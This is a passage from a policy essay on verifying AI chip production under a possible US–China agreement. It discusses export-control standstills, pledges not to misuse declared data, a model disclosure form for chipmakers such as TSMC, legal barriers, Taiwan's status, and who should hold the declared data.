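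The US might also learn a declared fact independently some months later, from a satellite image or a company filing. By then its analysts would know which supplier to watch, and they could, even unintentionally, find another source for a fact they had first read in the declaration. If China complained, the US might be unable to name its real source without exposing an agent or an intercepted message. It would say that it had other information it could not discuss, but a dishonest government would give the same answer.

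Suppose that BIS adopts ten new controls in the two years after China's first declaration, all aimed at weaknesses that China declared. BIS would have adopted six of them without the declaration, but the other four depend on the declared data. All ten look suspicious to China. If China treats them all as breaches, it will be wrong about six and may destroy the agreement, but if it waits for proof, it will probably miss all four actual breaches.

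Dated records of prior knowledge would help. Before receiving the declaration, the United States could write down what it already believes about Chinese chip production and deposit the sealed document with a third party. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the document. The string would not reveal the contents, but anyone who later saw the document could recompute the string to confirm that nobody had altered the text. In a dispute, the United States would show the relevant pages to an agreed arbiter. In the example, a record that covered five of the six innocent rules would leave five rules unexplained, including the four real breaches. The share of breaches among the suspicious rules would rise from 40 to 80 per cent.

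A government could abuse such a record by filling it with contradictory guesses and revealing only the one that turned out right. The arbiter should therefore see the whole document, which should give one estimate and a confidence level for each item. The record would also go out of date, and later entries would prove little unless the analysts who wrote them had no access to China's declarations. The scheme therefore depends on separating the people who read them from those who advise on licences.

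Even a perfect record would miss some uses of the declarations, because BIS could act on them without publishing a rule for China to challenge. If a declaration showed that a control was having no effect, BIS could quietly move its investigators to something more promising. It might also drop a planned rule or take longer over licences for one supplier.

It is also unclear who could make the promise. A president can order BIS to respect it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council shaped the November 2026 rule, so a promise limited to BIS would leave out offices that already make export-control policy. The promise would need to cover every official who receives the data, including prosecutors. A later president could also withdraw the order, and BIS could then act quickly. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that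 the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual requirements to seek public comment and delay a rule's effective date.

A president's pledge would not stop Congress from writing controls into law, and members of Congress might learn the declared facts in briefings. A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to abandon, although under American law a later statute can override it. The Dutch and Japanese governments issue their own licences, so each would have to make the same pledge before it saw any of the data.

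A well-designed pledge might lower China's estimate of *p*, but seems unlikely to bring it from 60 to below 40 per cent. Drafters could avoid arguing about sources by agreeing a standstill, which would ban new controls on the declared items for some years, whatever the reason for them.

### Freezing the controls

The United States and China already have a narrow standstill on export controls. At Busan in October 2025, Washington agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule, which extends the Entity List to firms part-owned by listed companies, and Beijing agreed to suspend restrictions on rare-earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wider freeze in practice, with an effective pause in all American export-control actions that might seem to affect China.

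That wider pause ended in November 2026. On 5 November BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027, and eleven days later it released the new rule on data centres. Global Times reported that China accused the United States of departing from the leaders' consensus, but Washington could reply that it had kept the Affiliates Rule suspended, as promised. Neither side can prove its case without an agreed text defining what counts as a new control.

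The suspension also shows that a standstill can require little change in law. The Affiliates Rule remains on the books, and BIS can reinstate it without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). This makes it easy for Washington both to accept a standstill and to end it.

A ban on new published rules would not stop a government from tightening controls in other ways. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. CSIS reports that the Trump administration used such letters in 2025 to control chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics. The administration also suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. Slow licence reviews can have much the same effect. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology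 companies, published in March 2026, 56 per cent said their licence reviews averaged more than 180 days. A standstill would therefore need to cover letters and suspensions, and each side would have to report how many licences it had granted and how long its reviews took.

The main drawback for the United States is that it could not respond to evasion. By CSIS's count, BIS added an average of ten Chinese companies a year to the Entity List between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024. If BIS could not add more, a smuggler could set up a new company and carry on. Washington would want an exception for proven diversion, and China would worry that the supplier names it declared would provide the proof. One compromise would be to allow new listings only if an arbiter agreed that the evidence came from outside the declaration, though this would bring back some of the pledge's problems.

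The length of the standstill matters as much as its scope. In the example, the state needs three years to replace foreign memory. A one-year standstill that held would reduce its possible loss from 375,000 chips to 250,000. At a 60 per cent chance of misuse afterwards, the expected loss would be 150,000, equal to the value of the agreement. A two-year standstill would halve the expected loss to 75,000, so the state would declare. Two-month extensions, like the latest one, would do little to protect facts that stay sensitive for years.

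### Relaxing named controls as declarations are verified

Relaxing the controls gives China a benefit it can measure. The United States might license the sale of a fixed number of chips to China once inspectors had confirmed its list of fabs, then more after a year in which its declared figures for wafers, memory and finished chips were consistent. The sales would stop if inspectors found a hidden production line, and China could stop declaring if Washington failed to issue the licences, which China would know at once.

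CSIS warns that trading controls for economic concessions makes allies doubt that the controls were ever about security. Allies also fear being left with the costs if Washington reverses course. But CSIS says governments traditionally adjusted controls when an adversary changed its behaviour. A licence granted because inspectors had verified a limit on chip production would fit that practice better than the 2025 deal, in which Washington lifted its controls on design software to get rare earths.

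Chips are a safer concession than tools because the United States can stop deliveries and the chips already delivered will age. The quantity still matters, since a hundred thousand H200s would be a modest reward, while the three million in McGuire's calculation would transform China's position.

The three bills that congressional leaders have cleared for the annual defence act would restrict what a president can offer if they become law. The Trump administration had given technical feedback on one and added provisions to another but endorsed none by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

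The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Kasanmascheff reports that the bill, as introduced in the House, would also give Congress 30 days to stop certain chip licences by joint resolution. A president can veto a joint resolution, so this would limit a promised sale less than the ban would. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

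The MATCH Act would limit a bargain over production most, because it would write controls on chip-making tools into law. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* concludes that no later administration could then undo them alone. The version introduced in April 2026 named five Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, and set a presumption that licenses for tools, spare parts and support at all their plants would be denied, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Negotiators have since replaced the bill's outright ban on foreign toolmakers servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

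The bill would give allies time to adopt matching controls before Washington imposed its own on their companies. The April version allowed 150 days, while in December Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* put the period at eight months. People's Daily Online's *China warns against U.S. export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has promised "resolute and necessary measures" in response to the bill.

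If the bill passes, an American negotiator could still offer licences for H200-class chips but would need Congress's approval to offer lithography machines. China might then doubt any promise about tools, even if the president were sincere. A provision letting the president waive the tool controls once declarations were verified would keep that offer available.

The offer is also becoming less valuable to China. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chip-making tool sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. As Chinese firms make better substitutes, China has less to gain from relaxed tool controls, but also less to lose if someone misuses its data.

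### Licensing trade jointly

The most ambitious choice is to replace national controls with joint licensing by the parties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include some form of chip production tracking, but only two of those also include export controls on fab equipment. The other four would track new chips but don't specify what should happen to the trade in the machines that make them.

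One that does is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a technical body to track new chips from the fab to a monitored data centre. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its first members. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

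Under the draft, the technical body would presume approval for sales of AI chips between parties. Sales of equipment for making AI chips would have no such presumption, and the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus after judging the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or withdraw from the treaty. Sales of either chips or equipment to buyers outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial.

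Scher and colleagues explain the difference by how long each purchase adds to a country's computing power. An AI chip typically has a useful life of only a few years, but a production line can make new ones for many years. They worry that a state might join, build a chip industry with imported equipment and then leave. In a hypothetical example, equipment that can make 100,000 chips a year would add 500,000 in five years, compared with 100,000 from a single sale of that many chips, and the buyer would keep the equipment if it withdrew. The Council could also cap total annual production so that no party built up a large surplus before leaving.

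For China, these terms would be much better than the present controls on chips but might change little on tools, because the United States could veto every equipment sale, much as one objection could block a purchase through Iran's procurement channel. China would have the same veto. Since the draft also requires consensus for transfers within a party's territory, China could block an American toolmaker from equipping an AI chip fab in the United States. Congress would probably find that harder to accept than selling more chips to China.

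The draft would need more work on two points before it could replace national controls. It does not restrict trade between parties in equipment for non-AI chips, but the same lithography machine can make processors for phones or for data centres. The parties would have to decide how to classify such machines, perhaps by the fab that receives them. The article on chip trade also does not oblige a government to repeal its own licence rules, so BIS could still refuse a sale that the technical body had approved, unless the text ruled that out.

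### Turning enforcement tools into verification tools

Whatever happens to the controls, some of the methods for enforcing them might also help to verify an agreement. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) review checks that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year, from data centre inspections to closer scrutiny of buyers. They argue that using these checks on exports now would test methods that a later international agreement could adopt.

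One check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The method provides little information about chips still in transit or in a warehouse, and Avellar and Grunewald would combine it with video checks and visits.

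Visits can fail too. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and set out non-working replicas with serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether equipment runs. Cost is another obstacle, since they doubt that even the $450 million requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027 would close its resource gap.

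Some of this tracking is on its way. The Chip Security Act includes a tracking requirement, and Nvidia said in late November that it would require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. An industry group that included Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

China may not trust tools with this history. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). People who attended the two governments' 2024 talks on AI in Switzerland said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI and soon turned to export controls. Later that year the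 two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, but that agreement did not require China to accept foreign monitoring software.

China would find it hard to accept location software that reports to Washington in its data centres, especially if BIS had used it the year before to catch Chinese buyers. An agreement could have both sides run the servers and examine the code, and could keep the results from licensing officials. Even then, the software would help account for imported chips but would not show how many chips China's own fabs had made. China might offer its own tracking system for those chips, but American inspectors would have similar doubts about software written by Huawei.

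## What US and allied chipmakers would have to disclose in return

China would want production figures from the other side before it published its own. Washington could most easily offer figures for plants on American soil, but Beijing would learn very little from them, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and make few of them at home.

TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, and no other company can match the scale or yield of CoWoS, its process for joining AI processors to their memory. SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea. Micron, the only American HBM maker, produces most of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. TSMC makes processors for Nvidia in Arizona, but when production began there in 2025, the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. An accurate count of finished AI chips made in the United States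 could have been close to zero that year, even though American companies installed millions.

TSMC's concentration in Taiwan will change slowly. *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* (Liu, 2025) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that at least 80 per cent of TSMC's capacity will still be in Taiwan in 2030. TSMC is now building 20 fabs, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026).

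The United States and its allies would also have far more to disclose than China. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip numbers from public records, has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and attributed 1.12 million of them, under 6 per cent, to China. Few governments would have to take part. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that export controls help verification in one respect, because they concentrate computing power in fewer countries. The United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan would cover nearly all production.

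### Which companies would report

| Company | Main places where it makes parts of AI chips | What it would report |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan, with some production in Arizona | Wafers, dies, packaged chips |
| Samsung | South Korea | Wafers, HBM, packaged chips |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | HBM |
| Micron | Taiwan, Japan | HBM |
| Intel | United States, Ireland, Malaysia | Wafers, packaged chips |
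| ASE | Taiwan | Packaged chips |
| Amkor | South Korea | Packaged chips |

Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD would also have to make disclosures, but only about which country their chips end up in. Packagers know where they send finished chips, but that is often a server factory, so the designers are better placed to report the final country.

Some allied chipmakers have plants in China. Liu reports estimates that SK Hynix makes about 35 per cent of its DRAM there, and that TSMC's Nanjing fab accounts for around 3 per cent of the company's capacity. China would declare these plants if the agreement assigned them by territory, and the allies would if it assigned them by owner. It seems better to ask both sides to declare them. The two entries for each plant should match, just as Iraq's import notices were supposed to match its suppliers' notices.

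The Korean companies might worry more about disclosing to Washington than to Beijing. In 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew their standing permission to send American tools to their Chinese plants, and said it intended to license continued operation but not expansion or upgrades. A detailed declaration of what those plants were running would help the department enforce that policy.

It is harder to decide whether toolmakers should report. ASML and its American and Japanese counterparts never handle AI chips, but their delivery records could expose a fab that a state had not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking would become more valuable if dangerous AI systems came to need fewer chips, because a small secret fab might then be enough. But a full list of machines by plant would show China how TSMC balances its production lines and where it will expand next.

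In a workable compromise, toolmakers would report only lithography machines, by serial number and destination plant. Advanced logic chips are impossible to make without these machines, and ASML already publishes how many of each type it sells and what share of its sales goes to each region. Toolmakers would not have to report other tools, spare parts, software or repair visits. SMEE, the Chinese lithography maker, would report on the same terms, though most of the information about Chinese fabs would come from ASML.

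### A model return

The form below is designed for quarterly reports from each company. An item is essential if inspectors could not count chips without it, useful if it makes cheating harder to hide, and too revealing if the harm from disclosing it probably outweighs its value to the count. These judgements are proposals, since no government has published such a form.

| Item | What the company would report | Mark | Reason |
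|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Address, owner and production stage of each plant | Essential | Inspectors need a list to compare with what they find |
| Process generation | The most advanced generation at each site | Essential | It shows which plants could make AI processors |
| Wafer starts | Wafers begun for AI chips, as a company total | Essential | They limit the number of dies |
| Good dies | One total for all AI designs | Useful | It helps to reveal dies diverted before packaging |
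| Good dies by design | Nothing | Too revealing | They give away the yield of a customer's chip |
| HBM stacks | Number made, and number sent to each packager | Essential | Maker and packager can each report the same stack |
| Packaged chips | Number, by performance class | Essential | This is what an agreement would limit |
| Stocks of parts | Dies, HBM stacks and finished chips in storage | Essential | A state could otherwise hide output in a warehouse |
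| Stocks of materials | Nothing | Too revealing | They show how long a plant could survive an embargo |
| Shipments by destination | Finished chips by country | Essential | They connect production to data centres |
| Shipments by customer | Nothing | Too revealing | They amount to the company's order book |
| Planned expansion | Plants under construction and their opening dates | Useful | Parties could discuss new capacity before it exists |

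The count of good dies needs the most care, because a total hides yield much better for some companies than for others. Suppose a foundry starts 10,000 wafers for two designs, one with 60 dies to a wafer and the other with 90, and reports 450,000 good dies. Its yield was about 75 per cent if nearly all the wafers carried the first design and about 50 per cent if nearly all carried the second, so an outsider who does not know the mix cannot work out the yield. The hypothetical state discussed earlier has only one design, so its totals for wafers and good dies would reveal its yield of 35 per cent.

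The same line on the disclosure form would reveal SMIC's yield if Huawei placed most of SMIC's AI chip orders, but it would not reveal TSMC's, because TSMC makes AI chips for many designers.

### Filling in the form for TSMC

TSMC publishes more than most companies, so its results for July to September 2026 are a good test of how much of the form is already public. ANI's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) gives wafer revenue by process generation. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) adds revenue by use, and NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) lists TSMC's expansion plans. The latest geographical breakdown used here is for the last quarter of 2025 and comes from TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026).

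| Item | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Addresses in the annual report | Little |
| Process generation | 2 nm, 8% of wafer revenue; 3 nm, 33%; 5 nm, 28%; 7 nm, 10% | Output of each plant |
| Wafer starts | 4.476 million wafers shipped, of all kinds | Wafers for AI chips |
| Good dies | Nothing | The total |
| HBM stacks | Nothing | Stacks received for packaging |
| Packaged chips | Demand for CoWoS exceeds supply | The number |
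| Stocks of parts | Value of inventory, in money | Dies, stacks and chips in storage |
| Shipments by destination | North American customers, 74% of revenue; Chinese, 9% (late 2025) | Where the chips went |
| Planned expansion | New 3 nm fabs in Tainan in 2027 and 2028; second Arizona fab in late 2027; second Japanese fab in 2028 | Size of each plant |

Public sources cover chipmakers' planned plants well but give little detail about their current output of AI chips. High-performance computing brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue, but that category includes processors for ordinary computers and servers. TSMC assigns revenue to regions mainly by where the customer has its headquarters, so a chip that Nvidia ordered and sent to Malaysia counts as North American.

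Outsiders can estimate some of the missing figures. Total revenue was $46.7 billion, so 3-nanometre wafers brought in at most $15.4 billion. TSMC does not publish its prices, but at an assumed $20,000 to $25,000 a wafer, that revenue would represent about 620,000 to 770,000 wafers, or 14 to 17 per cent of all those shipped. A verifier needs to know how many of them became AI processors and how many went into phones, but that split remains unknown.

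Process figures also go out of date quickly. The share of TSMC's wafer revenue from 5-nanometre chips fell from 33 per cent in the second quarter to 28 per cent in the third (TSMC, 2026). TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, so a plant can become more advanced without new construction visible to satellites. An annual declaration would be too slow to track such changes.

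### What BIS already receives

BIS collects some of the missing data. Its *§ 743.9 Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”* requires fabs to report each quarter on certain advanced chips they make for "authorized" designers, including the designer's name, the products and the number of chips sold. Fabs must also attach a vetting form, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*, which is meant to catch companies that seek advanced foundry services to get around the controls.

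These reports leave out most AI chips. BIS created them to watch newer customers, who may be more likely to divert chips, so fabs need not report sales to designers that BIS has formally approved, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Other designers have until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval, according to BIS (2026), and the reports may cover even less as those designers are approved. A verifier given BIS's files would therefore learn almost nothing about Nvidia's volumes, though the files would contain a good deal about small designers.

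Packagers also hold a useful measurement, the transistor count. Under the January 2025 rule, an approved packager can verify a chip's transistor count as one way to show that the chip is not a restricted data-centre chip, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. This shows that packagers can sort chips by a physical property, which inspectors would also need to do.

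BIS sees only part of the trade in finished chips. The monthly reports introduced in November cover shipments to American-owned users in five countries. They state the product, its performance, the quantity, the date and the ultimate parent of each party, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Licence terms published in the Federal Register in January 2026 cap an exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. BIS needs both totals to enforce the cap. The terms also bar the exporter from diverting foundry capacity from American customers, which is difficult to check without data on how fabs allocate their wafers.

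No public body appears to collect total wafer starts for AI chips, the number of dies in storage, or the movement of HBM stacks between memory makers and packagers. The companies know their own figures, but nobody adds them up. Epoch AI's counts come closest to a total, but they cover only chips that already exist, and tracing those chips is difficult. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Excluding the chips it attributed to China, that left 3.36 million with a mix of smaller and unknown owners. That is three times the number attributed to China, so a Chinese verifier would ask about them.

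### What companies refused in 2021

In September 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies throughout the supply chain to answer a questionnaire within 45 days. It wanted chipmakers to report which process generations they ran, what stocks they held, how long customers waited and who their top three customers were for each product. Answering was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that she could compel answers from companies that did not cooperate.

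South Korea's trade minister complained that the questions were too broad and covered trade secrets. Taiwan's economy ministry promised to help its companies if they faced unreasonable demands, and TSMC said it would not disclose sensitive customer information. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix answered by the November deadline. TSMC said it had included no data on specific customers, and Korean newspapers reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had also withheld customer names and had given inventory figures by broad product type.

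So the companies resisted disclosing customer names most and compromised on totals, which is the main reason for leaving customers off the model form. They would probably resist a chip agreement more than they did the 2021 request, which came from an ally and had the stated purpose of relieving a shortage that hurt everyone. A drafter could test the form on the industry before showing it to China, starting with the Semiconductor Industry Association. Its members make up more than 99 per cent of the American chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of foreign firms, according to SIA (2025).

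Even totals that reveal no company's secrets can show rival governments where a country's manufacturing is vulnerable. In January 2022 Commerce published a summary of the answers, reporting that the typical chip stock of manufacturers that use chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. Commerce also warned that a few weeks' disruption at a foreign chip plant could shut American factories.

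Licensing now gives BIS some of the customer data it could not get by asking. After the November 2026 rule, TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including phone chips, while they applied for licences, according to Exame (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance and Kunlun, Baidu's AI chip unit, while TSMC makes processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo phones. A Chinese negotiator could fairly say that Washington already sees some of the orders Chinese companies place with foreign fabs.

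### Legal barriers

American law would prevent BIS from simply forwarding its files. The Export Control Reform Act keeps companies' licensing and reporting information confidential unless the commerce secretary decides releasing it is in the national interest. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authority. A secretary could perhaps rely on the national-interest exception, but companies that had reported under a promise of secrecy would object, and a later secretary could reverse the decision. A new law requiring the reports and authorising their transfer would be safer.

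Commerce already collects declarations from private companies for the IAEA, and its request for comments on the forms is open until January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026). It also collects them for the OPCW under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs both programmes. American companies are used to sending treaty declarations to the agency that writes export controls, but China would be unlikely to accept that arrangement for its own data.

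Inspections could also qualify as exports, because disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can legally be an export. Training material from the industry body SEMI (2026) lists facility tours that involve visual inspection among the ways this can happen. "Technology" in the legal sense is the information needed to develop, make or use a product. That probably excludes wafer counts but might include the arrangement of machines on a production floor. American law would need to exempt inspectors, because otherwise a Chinese inspector's visit to Intel's fab in Arizona could put Intel in breach of the controls.

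South Korea protects a list of "national core technologies", including advanced memory and foundry processes, under its Industrial Technology Protection Act. A company must notify the government before it exports one, or get approval if the state helped to pay for the research. The government has read this list broadly. When the families of sick Samsung workers sought official reports on the chemicals used in the company's plants, an expert committee found in 2018 that parts of the reports contained core technology. The legislature then restricted public bodies from releasing such information. If workplace safety reports can contain protected technology, a list of the process generations at each site could too. Seoul would therefore need to settle in law whether Samsung could disclose such a list before the company signed any agreement.

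Under a 2022 amendment to Taiwan's National Security Act, stealing core technologies or disclosing them without authorisation for the benefit of foreign or mainland Chinese bodies carries up to 12 years in prison. Taiwan's 2023 list of core technologies includes chip-making at 14 nanometres and below and some advanced packaging. A company may disclose its own secrets if the government agrees, but much of what TSMC knows about a chip belongs to the customer, so disclosing it would also require changes to TSMC's contracts.

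Disclosure also raises a competition-law concern. Samsung and SK Hynix's predecessor both pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing memory prices, and regulators would worry about a repeat if the three HBM makers could read one another's output and expansion plans. Each company should therefore report to an official body and never see its competitors' filings.

### Taiwan's status

TSMC, the most important company that would have to report on the allied side, operates mainly in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory and most governments do not recognise as a state. China would refuse to join an agreement that Taiwan signed as a party. If China signed on Taiwan's behalf, it could declare TSMC's fabs as its own, which neither Taipei nor Washington would accept.

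Drafters could avoid the word "state" in the reporting article and instead list companies and plants by name and address in an annex. A clause would specify that nothing in the annex affects any party's position on sovereignty. TSMC and ASE would then report as companies. American export rules already do something similar by naming Taiwan beside two groups of countries. According to Holland & Knight, designers outside "Country Groups A:1, A:5 and Taiwan" cannot qualify as authorised.

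Company-level reporting still needs the Taiwanese government's consent. Taiwanese law forbids companies to make agreements with mainland authorities on matters of government power without authorisation, and that ban might cover agreements with a body that includes China. A company also cannot promise inspectors access to sites it does not control. If China suspected that there was an undeclared packaging plant outside Taichung, TSMC would have no authority to let inspectors in.

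The IAEA's inspections in Taiwan suggest a way to avoid some of this. The agency ended official relations with Taipei in 1971, when it recognised the government in Beijing, but it has continued to inspect Taiwan's reactors under agreements that include one with both Taiwan and the United States. China has tolerated this for half a century. A chip agreement could work the same way. The United States would be legally responsible for ensuring that Taiwanese companies report, and an international body would carry out the inspections. Washington could enforce the reporting because TSMC depends on American tools and customers.

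China benefited from the nuclear arrangement because inspections helped keep Taiwan from building a bomb. It would benefit from chip disclosures too, since it needs TSMC's figures more than any others. Taiwan's interest is less obvious. Many Taiwanese believe the world's dependence on their fabs protects them from attack, and a government in Taipei would hesitate to describe those fabs to Beijing through an agreement it had not been allowed to sign. Taipei would want to help write the annex, and would probably want a rule barring mainland Chinese officials from serving as inspectors in Taiwan.

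### How China could use the allied return

China has export controls of its own. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, and in December 2024 it banned exports of both, along with antimony, to the United States, though it later suspended the ban. In 2025 it began requiring licences for tungsten, which forms electrical contacts inside chips, and for several rare earths, including yttrium, which protects the inside of etching machines.

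The rules China announced in October 2025 went further. They would have required licences even for some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review if the buyer meant to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or certain advanced memory. Beijing suspended these rules after the Busan meeting. If Beijing revived them, its licensing officials could use a declaration of process generations by site to identify the plants that needed review. The harm would be modest because the process generation of most large allied fabs is public, unlike that of Huali's line in Shanghai.

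Stocks of materials would be much more dangerous to declare. China normally allows itself 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide on an export licence. If a fab declared an eight-week stock of yttrium parts, an official in Beijing would see that he could stop its production for a week by handling its application at the normal pace, without refusing it. If the fab declared a six-month stock, he would look for another target. China has also used licensing to gather such information. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's commerce ministry was asking foreign buyers of rare earths for production details and customer lists.

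This suggests that companies on both sides should declare what goes into the chip count and leave out what only keeps the fab running. An inspector can use HBM stacks to calculate how many chips a country could have made, but its stock of yttrium does not help with that calculation. This rule would also protect China, because its declaration would leave out the spare parts and repair contracts its fabs rely on, though it would still show China's dependence on imported memory.

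### Whether equal forms are fair

Arms agreements usually give each side the same form to fill in, which governments find easy to defend at home. For chips, using the same form would produce some unequal results, starting with errors in measurement. An error of one per cent in the number of wafers TSMC shipped last quarter would be nearly 45,000 wafers. With 60 dies to a wafer, half of them good, and two dies in each chip, those wafers could supply about 670,000 AI chips if memory and packaging were available, more than half the number that Epoch AI attributes to China. An error of one per cent in the hypothetical state's count of advanced wafers over the same three months would be enough for 8,400 chips.

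TSMC's figure includes older processes, so the error in a line covering only AI wafers would be smaller. But if both sides could be wrong by the same percentage, the larger producer could still hide far more. The IAEA deals with this by setting its detection goals in kilograms, whatever the size of the plant. Its goal for plutonium is eight kilograms, roughly the amount that could go into one bomb. A chip agreement could similarly set the permitted discrepancy as a number of chips of a given performance. Allied companies would then have to measure more precisely than Chinese ones, and probably accept more visits.

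A standard of equal secrecy would instead favor asking less of China. TSMC already publishes so much that identical forms would reveal more new facts about SMIC. China could reasonably ask to give less detail, for example a range instead of an exact number of good dies. The United States would reply that China chose to keep its industry obscure, or that the export controls did not stop CXMT from issuing a prospectus. But China will decide whether to sign based on how much disclosure would harm it, and neither reply reduces that harm.

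The allies could narrow the gap by disclosing figures for a past year before China discloses anything. The total number of AI chips packaged in 2025 would reveal little about what any company can do now, and China could check it against its own estimates before committing itself.

South Korea and Taiwan would still have to agree, and the bargain looks worse to them. Their companies would supply most of the information, while the limits the United States won on Chinese AI would mainly serve American interests. Both governments would want something in return. South Korea might well ask for lasting permission to upgrade Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China, in which case the United States would have to relax its export controls to get its own allies to report.

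## Deciding who holds the declared data and how much they see

Who holds the declared data can matter as much as which items are declared. China's yield and memory figures would harm China far more if BIS held them than if an inspector did. Drafters can also limit what the holder learns, either by making the figures less precise or by letting a state seal its declaration and open it a little at a time.

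### Three possible custodians

In the simplest arrangement, each government sends its declaration straight to the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missile lists. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time. The arrangements states chose may not be the ones that best protected their secrets.

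Under direct exchange, American officials would read China's declaration. They could pass its yield figures to BIS without a leak in the ordinary sense, because the data would stay within the government. China would probably find out only when a new control appeared, and would then have the same difficulty proving misuse as under a non-use pledge. The agreement could at least name a receiving office outside the Commerce Department. For the missile treaties, Washington and Moscow sent notifications through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and the American center is in the State Department. But a president could still order the receiving office to share the data with Commerce.

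The two sides would run a joint technical body together. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would jointly appoint its director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and each could veto the body's decisions. The body would have to protect commercial and state secrets, but it would also share details of declared training runs with both governments so that each could verify them independently. If the same rule applied to production data, the joint body would delay Washington's access to China's figures but not prevent it.

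Scher and colleagues mention originator control, a possible safeguard that intelligence agencies use when they share information. The recipient needs the originating agency's permission to pass anything on, so China could refuse to let American officials send plant figures to BIS. A partner who breaks the rule risks receiving nothing more, but only if the other side finds out. The draft's rules for training data would help detect violations, since they include supervised access, logs and protection against copying. A log might expose someone who opened SMIC's file for no good reason, but it would not show that an official entitled to read the file had passed on a number from memory.

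A neutral secretariat employs its own staff, as the IAEA and the OPCW do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new body of this kind for a multilateral AI treaty, partly because states would find it harder to dismiss its conclusions as politically motivated. A chip agreement would be multilateral in practice, since Taiwanese and South Korean companies would supply most of the figures.

The inspections in Iraq show why it matters who pays the staff. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying them. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC later that year, it wanted the new body's staff to be international civil servants.

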